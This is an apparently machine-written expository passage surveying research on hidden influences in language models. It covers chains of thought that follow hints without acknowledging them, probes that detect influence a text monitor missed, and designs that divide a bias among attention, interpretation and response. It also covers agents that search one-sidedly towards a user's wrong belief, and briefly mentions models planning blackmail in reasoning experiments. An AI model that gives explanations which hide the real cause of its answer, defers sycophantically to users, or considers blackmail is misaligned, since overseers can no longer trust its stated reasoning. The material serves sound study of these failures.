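In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of solved multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models then tended to choose the first option in new questions too. Their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern, much like the shoppers' explanations for preferring one pair of stockings.

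Those models had not been trained to think at length before answering, as current reasoning models are. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that had. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

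Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model classified whether each chain of thought relied openly on the hint. The average rate of open reliance was 70%, ranging from 40% to 90% across models, and it varied greatly with the kind of hint.

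| What the hint told the model | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question mark this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the closest of these to a user's stated view, and almost half the chains it influenced did not acknowledge it. But the rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75% here, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Under a second method, which mostly searched for key phrases, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97%, but a chain can mention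 the professor without giving his opinion as the reason for its answer.

Users may see even less if they read only the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers also leave out much of the reasoning simply because they are shorter.

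*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a user's hope leads a model to look for A's strengths, and the model then favors A because of the strengths it finds. Its chain would give the reasons for its answer but not the reason it looked for them. Someone who read only the chain would see a fair argument from one-sided evidence and might not notice the bias at the attention stage.

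### Detecting the influence from internal states

If a chain of thought omits the influence, a researcher can look for it in the model's internal states with a probe, a classifier trained to detect a property from those states. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). They took their questions from four sets, covering academic subjects, algebra, school science and common sense.

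Each model answered every question without a hint, and again with a hint towards each option in turn. One kind of hint gave an expert's opinion, another put the option in a tag marked as the correct choice, and a third made it look as if the model had already chosen that option. Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted the responses by comparing each hinted answer with the unhinted one.

| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
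|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as before |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

Motivated and aligned responses look alike to someone who sees only the hinted run. To make telling them apart harder, the researchers used a keyword search to remove chains of thought that mentioned the expert or metadata hint. They then trained probes on the residual stream just before the chain of thought began and just after it ended.

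Their probe compares a new state with labelled examples. For two states *x* and *x′*, it calculates

similarity = exp(−√((*x* − *x′*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *x′*)) / *L*)

Here *M* determines how much each direction in the state counts, and *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Training adjusts *M* over ten rounds, giving more weight to the directions that best predict the label. In most cases this worked better than a simple linear probe.

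For comparison, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The probes applied before any reasoning distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as this monitor did. The probes applied after the reasoning outperformed the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

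In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones. Their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, was between 65% and 82%. Guessing would score 50%.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the chain of thought, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. For Qwen, on academic questions with the expert hint, they also measured accuracy at different points in the chain. At one middle layer, it was 99% at the start, fell close to chance midway and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

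These results show that internal states can contain information about a hint's influence that the monitor missed in the text. The text may still have contained that information. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small model working from instructions, so a stronger or specially trained monitor might have found more.

"Motivated" also has a broader meaning here than in psychology. A model can be right to treat an expert's or a user's opinion as evidence and follow it. The hint that produced the most motivated responses presented an option as the model's own earlier answer and came with a request to explain its reasoning, which is close to an instruction to defend that option.

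### Why a probe does not locate a cause

A probe shows that an internal state contains some information, but the rest of the model may not use it. Suppose the state of the model forecasting the contract has two parts:

state = *e* × *u* + *s* × *w*

The number *e* measures how far the evidence favours A, and *s* measures how strongly the user hopes for A. The directions *u* and *w* have length one and are at right angles. A probe that reads along *w* will recover *s* perfectly, but if the later layers read only along *u*, changing *s* will not change the forecast.

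Mirtaheri and Belkin found a real case like this. Their probes could recover the hinted option at the end of the chain of thought even when the model had chosen a different answer.

A probe can also succeed without detecting the hint's influence. In aligned cases, the hint points to the option the model would have chosen anyway, which is often the correct one, while in motivated cases it points to a different option. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting only whether the model already favoured the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

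The dip in the middle of Qwen's chain is just as hard to interpret. The probe read the state one position at a time, and the hint remained in the prompt, where attention heads could still copy from it. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the hint had stopped influencing the model. The late rise may partly reflect the emerging answer, since the answer and the hinted option are the same in motivated and aligned cases.

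A probe may be able to predict a motivated answer before the chain of thought begins even if the model has not yet decided on it. Before the forecaster opens a file, a colleague who knows about her $1,000 might predict that she will choose A. She may still go on to search selectively, discount the layoffs report, or judge the odds to be even and guess A. The probe's early prediction is likewise compatible with a bias in attention, interpretation or response, and the pressure may also build up while the model reasons.

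Karvonen and colleagues also found a gap between information and cause, using other tools. They gave a capable model three tools for describing another model's internal states, and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For one tool, a judge model found an explicit statement that the prompt content caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter behaviour.

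To establish that an internal state affects the answer, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by replacing a state from one run with the matching state from another.

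## How can interventions divide an error among the stages?

A researcher can remove the user's hope from a prompt, run the model again and see how much the hope changed the forecast. That comparison doesn't show at which stage the change occurred. To find out, she has to let the hope influence one stage while keeping it from the others. Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis. It measures how much of a cause's effect passes through each step between the cause and the outcome.

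### The chain from wish to answer

Three equations describe the three-stage account as a chain, with a place at each step where the forecaster's wish for A can act:

evidence = select(case, *w*₁)

assessment = assess(evidence, *w*₂)

answer = respond(assessment, *w*₃)

Each *w* is 1 if the wish can influence that step and 0 if it can't. Each step takes its input from the one before, so a one-sided selection also changes the assessment and the answer. The effect of the wish at the attention stage includes those changes.

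Normally the three values are equal. A forecaster who knows about her $1,000 knows about it throughout, so a researcher can't separate the stages by watching her work. The researcher could keep the money secret until she had chosen her reports, or until she had assessed them, but couldn't make her forget it once she knew. So only four of the eight combinations are possible, unless a different person does each job.

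Medical statisticians study causal chains with the same structure. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, consider how a mother's exposure to lead might affect her baby's birth weight, then a marker in the child's blood, and then the child's body mass index. They give each step its own value of the exposure, much as the equations above give each stage its own *w*. The general formula in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020) divides a total effect into one more part than there are intermediate steps. Here there are two intermediate steps, the evidence and the assessment, so the formula gives three parts, one for each stage.

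### Splitting a cause into parts

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, propose splitting a cause into parts that act by different routes. In their smoking example, they assume that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes cause them without affecting blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure and a smoker's exposure to the other toxins. A trial could give people nicotine, the other toxins, both or neither, and measure the effect of each route directly.

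This approach avoids a problem with older definitions of direct and indirect effects. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) points out that those definitions can require combinations that no experiment can produce, such as the same person both receiving and not receiving a treatment.

Language models make such experiments easier, because a researcher can copy text from one run into another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* separates two routes for a hint in this way. The hint can change the answer through the written reasoning, or directly when the model chooses its final option. If *P* is the probability of the hinted option, then

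direct effect = *P*(hint in the question, reasoning written without it) − *P*(no hint in either)

indirect effect = *P*(no hint in the question, reasoning written with it) − *P*(no hint in either)

In three small models, a hint that a Stanford professor favoured an option had an indirect effect, through the reasoning, on all three sets of questions. A tag that gave the answer away acted mostly directly, whereas black squares marking the suggested option acted mostly through the reasoning. The analysis covered only chains of thought that a judge model classified as not mentioning the hint. But the judge detected only 31% of the chains that did mention a hint, so some of those analysed probably mentioned it too.

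The experiment can't separate attention from interpretation, because a chain of thought both selects evidence and weighs it. The two effects also don't have to add up to the total effect of the hint. Each is measured against a run with no hint, so if the hint and the hinted reasoning reinforce each other, neither effect includes the extra change.

### Eight conditions

The following design extends the idea to three stages. It is a construction from known methods, not an established test. Three separate runs of the same model divide the forecaster's job between them:

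1. The searching run receives the titles of 40 reports on the two companies and returns the numbers of the eight it wants to use.
2. The assessing run receives those eight reports, word for word, and returns the probability that A will win.
3. The answering run receives only that probability and names a company.

The researcher adds one sentence to each run's instructions, either the wish "I hope A beats B" or the neutral sentence "A and B are both bidding". Two possible sentences for each of three runs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The instructions always ask for the most accurate forecast. She tests every condition on many contracts, then repeats the experiment with a user who hopes B wins.

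Dividing the work might change the model's behaviour. Robins and colleagues describe a check for this problem in medical trials, which is that the parts of a treatment, given together, should have the same effect as the original treatment. They may not if the original contains another ingredient. The equivalent check here adds two conditions in which a single run does the whole job, once with the wish and once without. If the single run predicts A about as often as the three runs do, the division becomes more believable, although the single run could still reach the same totals in a different way.

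### A worked example

The rates in this table are invented.

| Runs that see the wish | Forecasts of A |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Searching (attention) | 55% |
| Assessing (interpretation) | 48% |
| Answering (response) | 46% |
| Searching and assessing | 70% |
| Searching and answering | 62% |
| Assessing and answering | 55% |
| All three | 80% |

The wish raises forecasts of A by 40 percentage points in total, but the share attributed to attention depends on the order in which the researcher shows the wish to the three runs. If she shows it to the searching run first, forecasts of A rise from 40% to 55%, or 15 points. If she shows it to the searching run last, after the other two have seen it, that step raises forecasts from 55% to 80%, or 25 points.

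Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. The 15 points are the harm a biased search does when every later stage is neutral. The 25 points are what a developer would gain by hiding the user's hope from the searching run and changing nothing else.

The figures differ because the stages interact. Attention alone adds 15 points and interpretation alone adds 8, so they would add 23 together if each acted independently. In fact they add 30. The extra 7 points are their interaction:

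70 − 55 − 48 + 40 = 7

The same calculation gives an interaction of 1 point between attention and response and 1 point between interpretation and response. Another 2 points appear only when all three runs include the wish. The separate effects and the interactions add up to the whole change: 15 + 8 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 40.

There are six orders in which to add the wish to the three stages, and each divides the 40 points differently.

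| Order in which the stages receive the wish | Attention | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, interpretation, response | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Attention, response, interpretation | 15 | 18 | 7 |
| Interpretation, attention, response | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| Interpretation, response, attention | 25 | 8 | 7 |
| Response, attention, interpretation | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| Response, interpretation, attention | 25 | 9 | 6 |
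| Average | 19.7 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

Even the ranking of the stages changes between rows. Attention and interpretation look equally important in the top row, interpretation looks more important in two others, and attention looks almost three times as important as interpretation in the last. A researcher who worked with one person and could only delay telling that person about the money would get the last row, whether or not the researcher wanted that division.

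Kundu and colleagues say that their division depends on the order and is only one of several valid ones. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a common method that works like the last row. In that method, the earliest step's share includes every interaction involving that step, and the direct effect's share includes no interactions.

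The problem also arises in drug trials. In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) analysed a 9,340-patient trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. The drug might reduce deaths by preventing major cardiovascular events, by preventing damage to small blood vessels, or in some other way. The estimated effect of switching one route from placebo to drug can depend on whether the other routes are set to placebo or drug, and the separate effects may not add up to the total effect.

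### Averaging over the orders

The last line of the table uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. Each member receives the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. Attention joins first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two, so its Shapley average is

(15 + 15 + 22 + 16 + 25 + 25) / 6 = 19.7

The three averages always add up to the total, apart from rounding, and no order gets special treatment. But the averages still contain the interactions. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains, for a related statistical problem, that the Shapley rule divides an interaction equally among the factors involved. In the example, attention therefore gets half of each interaction between two stages and a third of the interaction among all three:

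15 + 7/2 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 19.7

Interpretation receives 8 + 7/2 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 12.7 points and response receives 6 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 7.7. Attention and interpretation produce the 7 points only when they act together. Giving 3.5 points to each follows a fairness convention and is not a finding about the model.

A developer can't tell from the Shapley averages alone how much hiding the wish from one stage would change the forecasts. In a second invented model, the stages don't interact, and the wish always adds 19.7 points at attention, 12.7 at interpretation and 7.7 at response. This model has the same Shapley averages as the original, but hiding the wish from the searching run would reduce forecasts of A by 19.7 points in this model and by 25 in the original.

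*Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (2026) treats an average over orders as only a descriptive summary and suggests reporting a small set of plausible orders when none is clearly better. With only eight conditions, a researcher can publish all eight rates.

Whether two effects interact also depends on the scale. Because percentages have a ceiling, two effects that add up in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of not-A) may not add up in percentage points. In the example, the order matters on both scales. In log odds, attention adds 0.61 if it comes first and 1.19 if it comes last.

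Estimating interactions takes a lot of data, because each estimate combines the random errors of at least four conditions. With 100 independent runs per condition, the standard error of the 7-point interaction would be almost 10 points. About 1,500 runs per condition would reduce it to 2.5 points.

### Replacing states within one run

Three separate runs may not work the way one ordinary run does, but activation patching lets a researcher intervene inside the ordinary run. She runs the model without the wish and saves its internal states. Then she runs it with the wish, but replaces one state, such as the residual stream at a particular layer and position, with the saved version. The model computes everything after that point from the replacement.

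To measure the result, she compares how strongly the model favours A over B:

*m* = log *P*(A) − log *P*(B)

The run that supplies the state is the donor, and the run that receives it is the target. The normalised recovery score is

*R* = (*m* after patching − *m* in the target) / (*m* in the donor − *m* in the target)

Suppose *m* is 1.5 with the wish and 0.5 without it, and replacing one state lowers *m* to 0.9. Then *R* = (0.9 − 1.5) / (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.6, so the replacement removes 60% of the effect. A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and 1 means it removed the whole effect. The score can also fall outside that range. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a negative score means patching moved the model away from the donor's answer.

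The formula becomes unstable when the wish has little effect. If the target and the donor differ by only 0.02, a chance movement of 0.1 produces a score of 5 or −5. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which uses patching to study how models read bar charts, therefore checks that the gap is never close to zero and leaves scores below 0 or above 1 as they are.

The score also depends on the choice of *m*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure based on logarithms, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. In the example, if A and B were the only options, the same patch would score 0.55 in probabilities.

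A high score shows that a state matters, but not which stage it belongs to. Changing where the user states her hope can help narrow this down. If the hope comes after the reports, the model's states at the reports' positions are the same with or without it, because they depend only on earlier text. The hope can then change only what the model later takes from those states or how it uses that information. If the hope comes before the reports, it can also change how the model reads them. A difference in results between the two arrangements would suggest that this early reading matters, although the order of a prompt may also affect models for unrelated reasons.

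Researchers also have to distinguish states that carry the wish from states that help produce any answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They patched states from a run with no user opinion into a run where the user backed a wrong option. They also patched them into a run with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped, so that the model gave a different letter for the same answer. A component that matters in both comparisons probably helps retrieve whatever answer the model gives. If it matters only when the user has stated an opinion, it is more likely to carry that opinion.

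### Moving part of the reasoning

Researchers can apply the same idea to a chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a hint made a reasoning model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain off after each sentence, attached each opening to the question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The model usually gave the hinted answer more often after longer openings, and the rate tended to rise gradually, with no single decisive sentence. It wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

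*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used this method to compare two kinds of misleading sentence, an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer and a bare assertion that the answer was correct. The typical fragment produced the wrong answer half the time once it included about 35% of the chain with the invented claim, compared with 72% with the bare assertion.

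The comparison doesn't establish that false evidence biases interpretation and a bare assertion biases the response. It used only 20 chains of each kind from one model, and it had no matched set of chains written without a misleading sentence. The model may commit to an answer late even without one. Position in the text also doesn't identify the stage, since a model can recall a new fact near the end of its reasoning or settle on an answer near the start.

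### Stages that feed back

Krizan and Windschitl wrote in a footnote that they presented searching and evaluating separately mainly to make the mechanisms easier to explain. They wrote that the two probably influence each other and often happen in parallel. For example, someone who accepts one report as valid may then find other reports with the same message more valid and relevant.

The eight-condition design prevents this kind of feedback because the assessing run can't request more evidence. A second version could let it request another report up to five times, in fixed wording with no comments added. If only the assessing run is given the wish, and it requests another report whenever the news about A is bad, the final set of reports would be one-sided even though the searching run was neutral.

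That bias began with a judgement about evidence but worked by changing what the model read. The researcher can separate the two effects by having a new run, which has not seen the wish, assess the final set of reports. Any increase in its estimate over a neutral assessment of the original eight reports would come from the extra reading. If allowing requests hardly changes any of the eight rates, feedback matters little for that task.

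### Traces of the wish

An assessment can reveal the wish that influenced it. If the assessment includes "the good news is that A looks strong", the answering run may infer what the user hopes for, even in a condition meant to hide it. The researcher would then blame interpretation for a bias that arose when the model answered.

Deleting every mention of the user's hope would not be enough, because Macar and colleagues found that fragments of reasoning written under a hint changed the answer without mentioning the hint. This result also has an innocent explanation, because such reasoning may contain a biased argument, which is what one stage should pass to the next.

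Restricting the assessment to a single probability removes most of the room for such traces. It also discards reasons that a careful forecaster might use, so a version with full written assessments is worth running too. In that version, the researcher can pair assessments that state the same probability, one from a run that saw the wish and one from a run that didn't. She then gives each to answering runs that haven't seen the wish. If the answers differ, something in the text besides the probability is affecting them. To find out whether it is the wish, she can ask another model to guess from each text which company the user hopes will win.

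### Unnatural text and states

An intervention may put the model in a situation that it would never reach on its own. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into models' written reasoning in scenarios where the models considered blackmail. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context had little effect on the decision. Sentences that the model produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects.

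*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) reports a similar result for social bias. Giving models unbiased reasoning generally made their answers less biased, but it helped less when a different model had written the reasoning. The eight-condition design should therefore use one model for all three jobs, and any text it receives from an earlier run should be one it produced for the same contract.

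Changing a model's internal states raises the same concern. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for studying the models that score answers during training, comes with a warning that patching can create states outside the model's normal range, especially when researchers replace a state with zeros. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the conclusions can depend on how researchers alter the prompt and which measure they use, and gives tentative evidence that some alterations make the model behave abnormally.

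The safest donor is therefore a real run whose prompt differs by only a few words. As a further check, the researcher can patch the original run with a state from a run in which the user expresses the same hope in different words. The answer should barely change. If this patch moves *m* by 0.4, a change of 0.6 from removing the hope is not convincing evidence.

### Parts that make up for each other

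Suppose two attention heads each carry information about the user's hope to where the model forms its answer, and either head is enough to make the model answer A. Replacing one head's output with its output from a run without the hope changes nothing, so each head scores 0. Replacing both outputs removes the whole effect, so a researcher who tested only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

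Patching in the opposite direction gives the opposite result. Inserting either head's output from the run with the hope into the run without it produces A, so each head scores 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Patching unbiased states into the biased run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the unbiased answer, while patching biased states into the unbiased run tests whether the states they replace were necessary to maintain that answer.

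The score in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* averages both directions. In this example, each head would score 0.5, which would hide that either can substitute for the other. Reporting the directions separately and patching heads in groups would reveal this.

Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence from a model's written reasoning, the model often expressed the same idea later. They therefore resampled the reasoning until the idea stayed out. Under their simpler method, different kinds of sentence had looked about equally important to the model's decision to blackmail. Once they had kept each idea out completely, the sentences in which the model planned the blackmail looked more important than the others.

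If one of the three runs compensates for another, the effect would appear in the eight rates. For example, an assessing run might discount its reports if they all praise A, but discount them less if it is told that the user hopes A will win. A biased search would then do more harm when the assessing run is also told of the wish, as in the invented example.

### When no unique division exists

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that if one intermediate step influences another, researchers can't divide the effect into a unique part for each, because some of it passes through both. The eight-condition design avoids this problem by assigning an effect to the run that was given the wish, not to every run that later passed the effect on. But the shares are still unique only if the amount the wish adds at each stage doesn't depend on what happens at the others.

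When it doesn't, the researcher can report a range for each stage. In the example, attention accounts for 15 to 25 points, interpretation for 8 to 18 and response for 6 to 10. Attention has a larger share than response in every order. Interpretation has a larger share than response in five of the six orders, but a smaller one when interpretation comes first and response last.

The division also depends on how the researcher separates the jobs. If the searching run summarised its eight reports instead of passing them on in full, its summaries would already contain some interpretation. The same wish might then appear to act more through the search, even though the model hadn't changed.

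The eight-condition design also makes the model state a probability before it names a company. If the model forms no separate assessment in an ordinary run, the eight rates describe only how it behaves when it has to work in stages, and the error in an ordinary run can't be divided among those stages in the same way.

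## Does a wish change which evidence the model uses?

An AI agent researching the contract would choose its own search terms, which reports to open and when to stop reading. These choices would show a bias at the attention stage only if they changed when the wish changed, and most experiments on how agents search have varied something other than the wish.

### One-sided searches without a wish

Models often test an idea by looking for evidence that fits it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. A model is given three numbers that follow a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and is told whether they follow the rule too, and it can repeat this up to 45 times. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model, given 2, 4 and 6, guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If it tries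 8, 10 and 12, the yes it gets can't expose the mistake, because those numbers fit both rules. A yes for 1, 2 and 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because they don't go up by two.

All eleven models, which date from 2025 or earlier, proposed more tests that fitted their guess than contradicted it. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on ran about seven fitting tests for every contradicting one and found the rule in 41% of games, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran about three for every two and found it in 73%. A fitting test can expose a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules in this experiment were broad, so such tests were less likely to help. Nothing in the experiment made one rule more desirable than another, so the models favoured their own guesses without any wish for them to be true.

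Agents also stop too early. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 of the hardest tasks, each time stopping on page 1 of 88 and buying an acceptable product rather than the best one. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Giving an agent permission to stop doesn't make it stop at the right time. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B stopped sooner when allowed to answer without evidence, regardless of what it had found.

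In the factory game, people needed fewer items to reach the conclusion they wanted. A matching experiment would compare how soon an agent stops gathering evidence after welcome and unwelcome findings. These studies of stopping did not make that comparison.

Research on how agents choose sources has a similar gap. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes agents that picked one of three news articles about the same event, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they picked. The agents evidently preferred some sources, but the researchers had not given them a reason to favour a conclusion. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) comes closer to providing such a reason, because its agents had assigned political identities. They tended to consult politically similar sources, even about an abstract pattern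 puzzle. But no answer to the puzzle was more left-wing or right-wing than another, so the agents' identities gave them no reason to want a particular answer.

A small bias at the start of a search can grow. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public research agent in paired searches of the same documents, ranking the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing ones first in the other. Both runs began with the same query. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs were using different queries and 75% had chosen a different sequence of documents. The researchers scored each document from −1 to 1 according to the side it supported. After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders.

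In a separate experiment with two smaller models, they replaced the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds, or both. The effect of document choice on a given question was fairly repeatable from run to run, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. For the decision to stop, the correlation was only about 0.10. A wish might affect either decision, but in these models the choice of documents tilted the evidence more consistently.

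### When the user believes a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did vary a pressure towards an answer. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and works. In each, three documents supported the correct author of a work and three supported a wrong one. The evidence for the correct author included first-hand records from the time, while the evidence for the wrong one consisted only of later attributions, so an agent that read both sides had good reason to choose correctly. Agents could search or open documents eight times in total.

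Some agents received only the question. Others also learned that the user believed the answer was a particular author (the wrong one), but wasn't sure and wanted the agent to check. The table shows the six models whose accuracy clearly fell. "Opposing evidence" means a document that supports the correct author, and each pair of figures gives the rate without the user's belief, then with it.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Search returned opposing evidence | Agent opened it |
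|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |

Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The other models went wrong at different stages. Luna and Sol seldom found the opposing evidence once the user had stated a belief, and Qwen3-Next found it but often didn't open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it nearly as often as before and still lost accuracy, so most of their errors must have arisen after they opened it.

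Sol looks like the clearest case of bias at the attention stage. Its accuracy fell by about as much as its chance of finding opposing evidence, and in the 66 runs where it opened such evidence despite the user's belief, it never adopted the user's answer. But those runs may have been easier than the rest, because Sol's own searches determined which runs were in that group.

A model may also search one-sidedly without preferring the user's answer. The user's belief raised the share of Luna's queries containing the wrong author's name from 14% to 79%. The search tool matched keywords, so those queries mostly returned documents about that author. But searching for the name is a natural first step for an agent asked to check it. The World Cup football experiment had the same problem, because the promise of money also drew attention to one team.

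A user who says "I doubt that it was Maren Corvane" names the same person but favours the opposite conclusion. If agents still searched mainly for documents that pointed to Corvane, the name would explain the one-sided search. If they instead searched mainly for documents that pointed away from Corvane, the user's belief would have to be part of the explanation.

Xiao and Yu also tested users who believed the correct answer. For Luna, a correct belief raised accuracy by 30.5 points, so accuracy was about 74 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong. That is a large effect under the definition of a wish used here, but it may include reasonable trust in the user as well as sycophancy, as Xiao and Yu acknowledge. It may also include ordinary confirmation bias, with the user supplying the first guess. When agents had to state their own guess before searching, the effects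 on accuracy were smaller and less consistent, but those guesses also differed from the users' in content and accuracy.

An added instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis restored 40 of Sol's 42 lost points and 30 of Luna's 43.5. The instruction evidently also affects how models assess evidence, so these figures can't be read as the share of the error that came from searching. It improved GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points while barely changing how often the model opened opposing evidence, and it made MiniMax less accurate even though MiniMax opened more of that evidence.

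### Choosing which analyses to run

A data analyst's evidence includes the results of the analyses she chooses to run. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs. For one of their four questions, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, they assigned twenty agents the role of a researcher with a pro-immigration view and twenty the role of one with an anti-immigration view. They instructed all forty agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred to report.

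Each group reported results that leaned towards its assigned belief. The average gap between their results was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

The logs show that the groups' average results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by the flow of new immigrants and less often by the number already living in a country. Across all the analyses, the flow measure more often gave a positive result.

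The first round did not differ between the agents, as it should have if the assigned belief had directly controlled which evidence they looked for. The agents seem to have reacted to what they found. One pro-immigration agent got a slightly negative estimate, attributed it to differences between countries and planned new analyses to remove them. An anti-immigration agent took a nearly identical estimate at face value. The search became one-sided because the agents judged early results by different standards. Krizan and Windschitl described this kind of feedback between searching and evaluating in their footnote. Choosing one analysis out of a hundred is part of the reporting step.

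A similar experiment used the same immigration question with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but found no detectable change in their estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told 20 runs of each agent to take the role of a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, which is, if anything, away from the assigned belief. The agents chose somewhat different methods, but they didn't shift towards the ones that had given anti-immigration human researchers more negative results.

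Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no stated belief, which is a weaker contrast than one between two opposing beliefs. Their agents also chose how many analyses to run, whereas Miao's agents had to continue for ten rounds and look at the results each time, so a small preference could build up. The models differed as well. Running both sets of instructions on one model would show which of these differences matters.

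Both experiments assigned a belief through a role, and agents might respond differently to a user who simply hopes for a result.

### Giving every agent the same evidence

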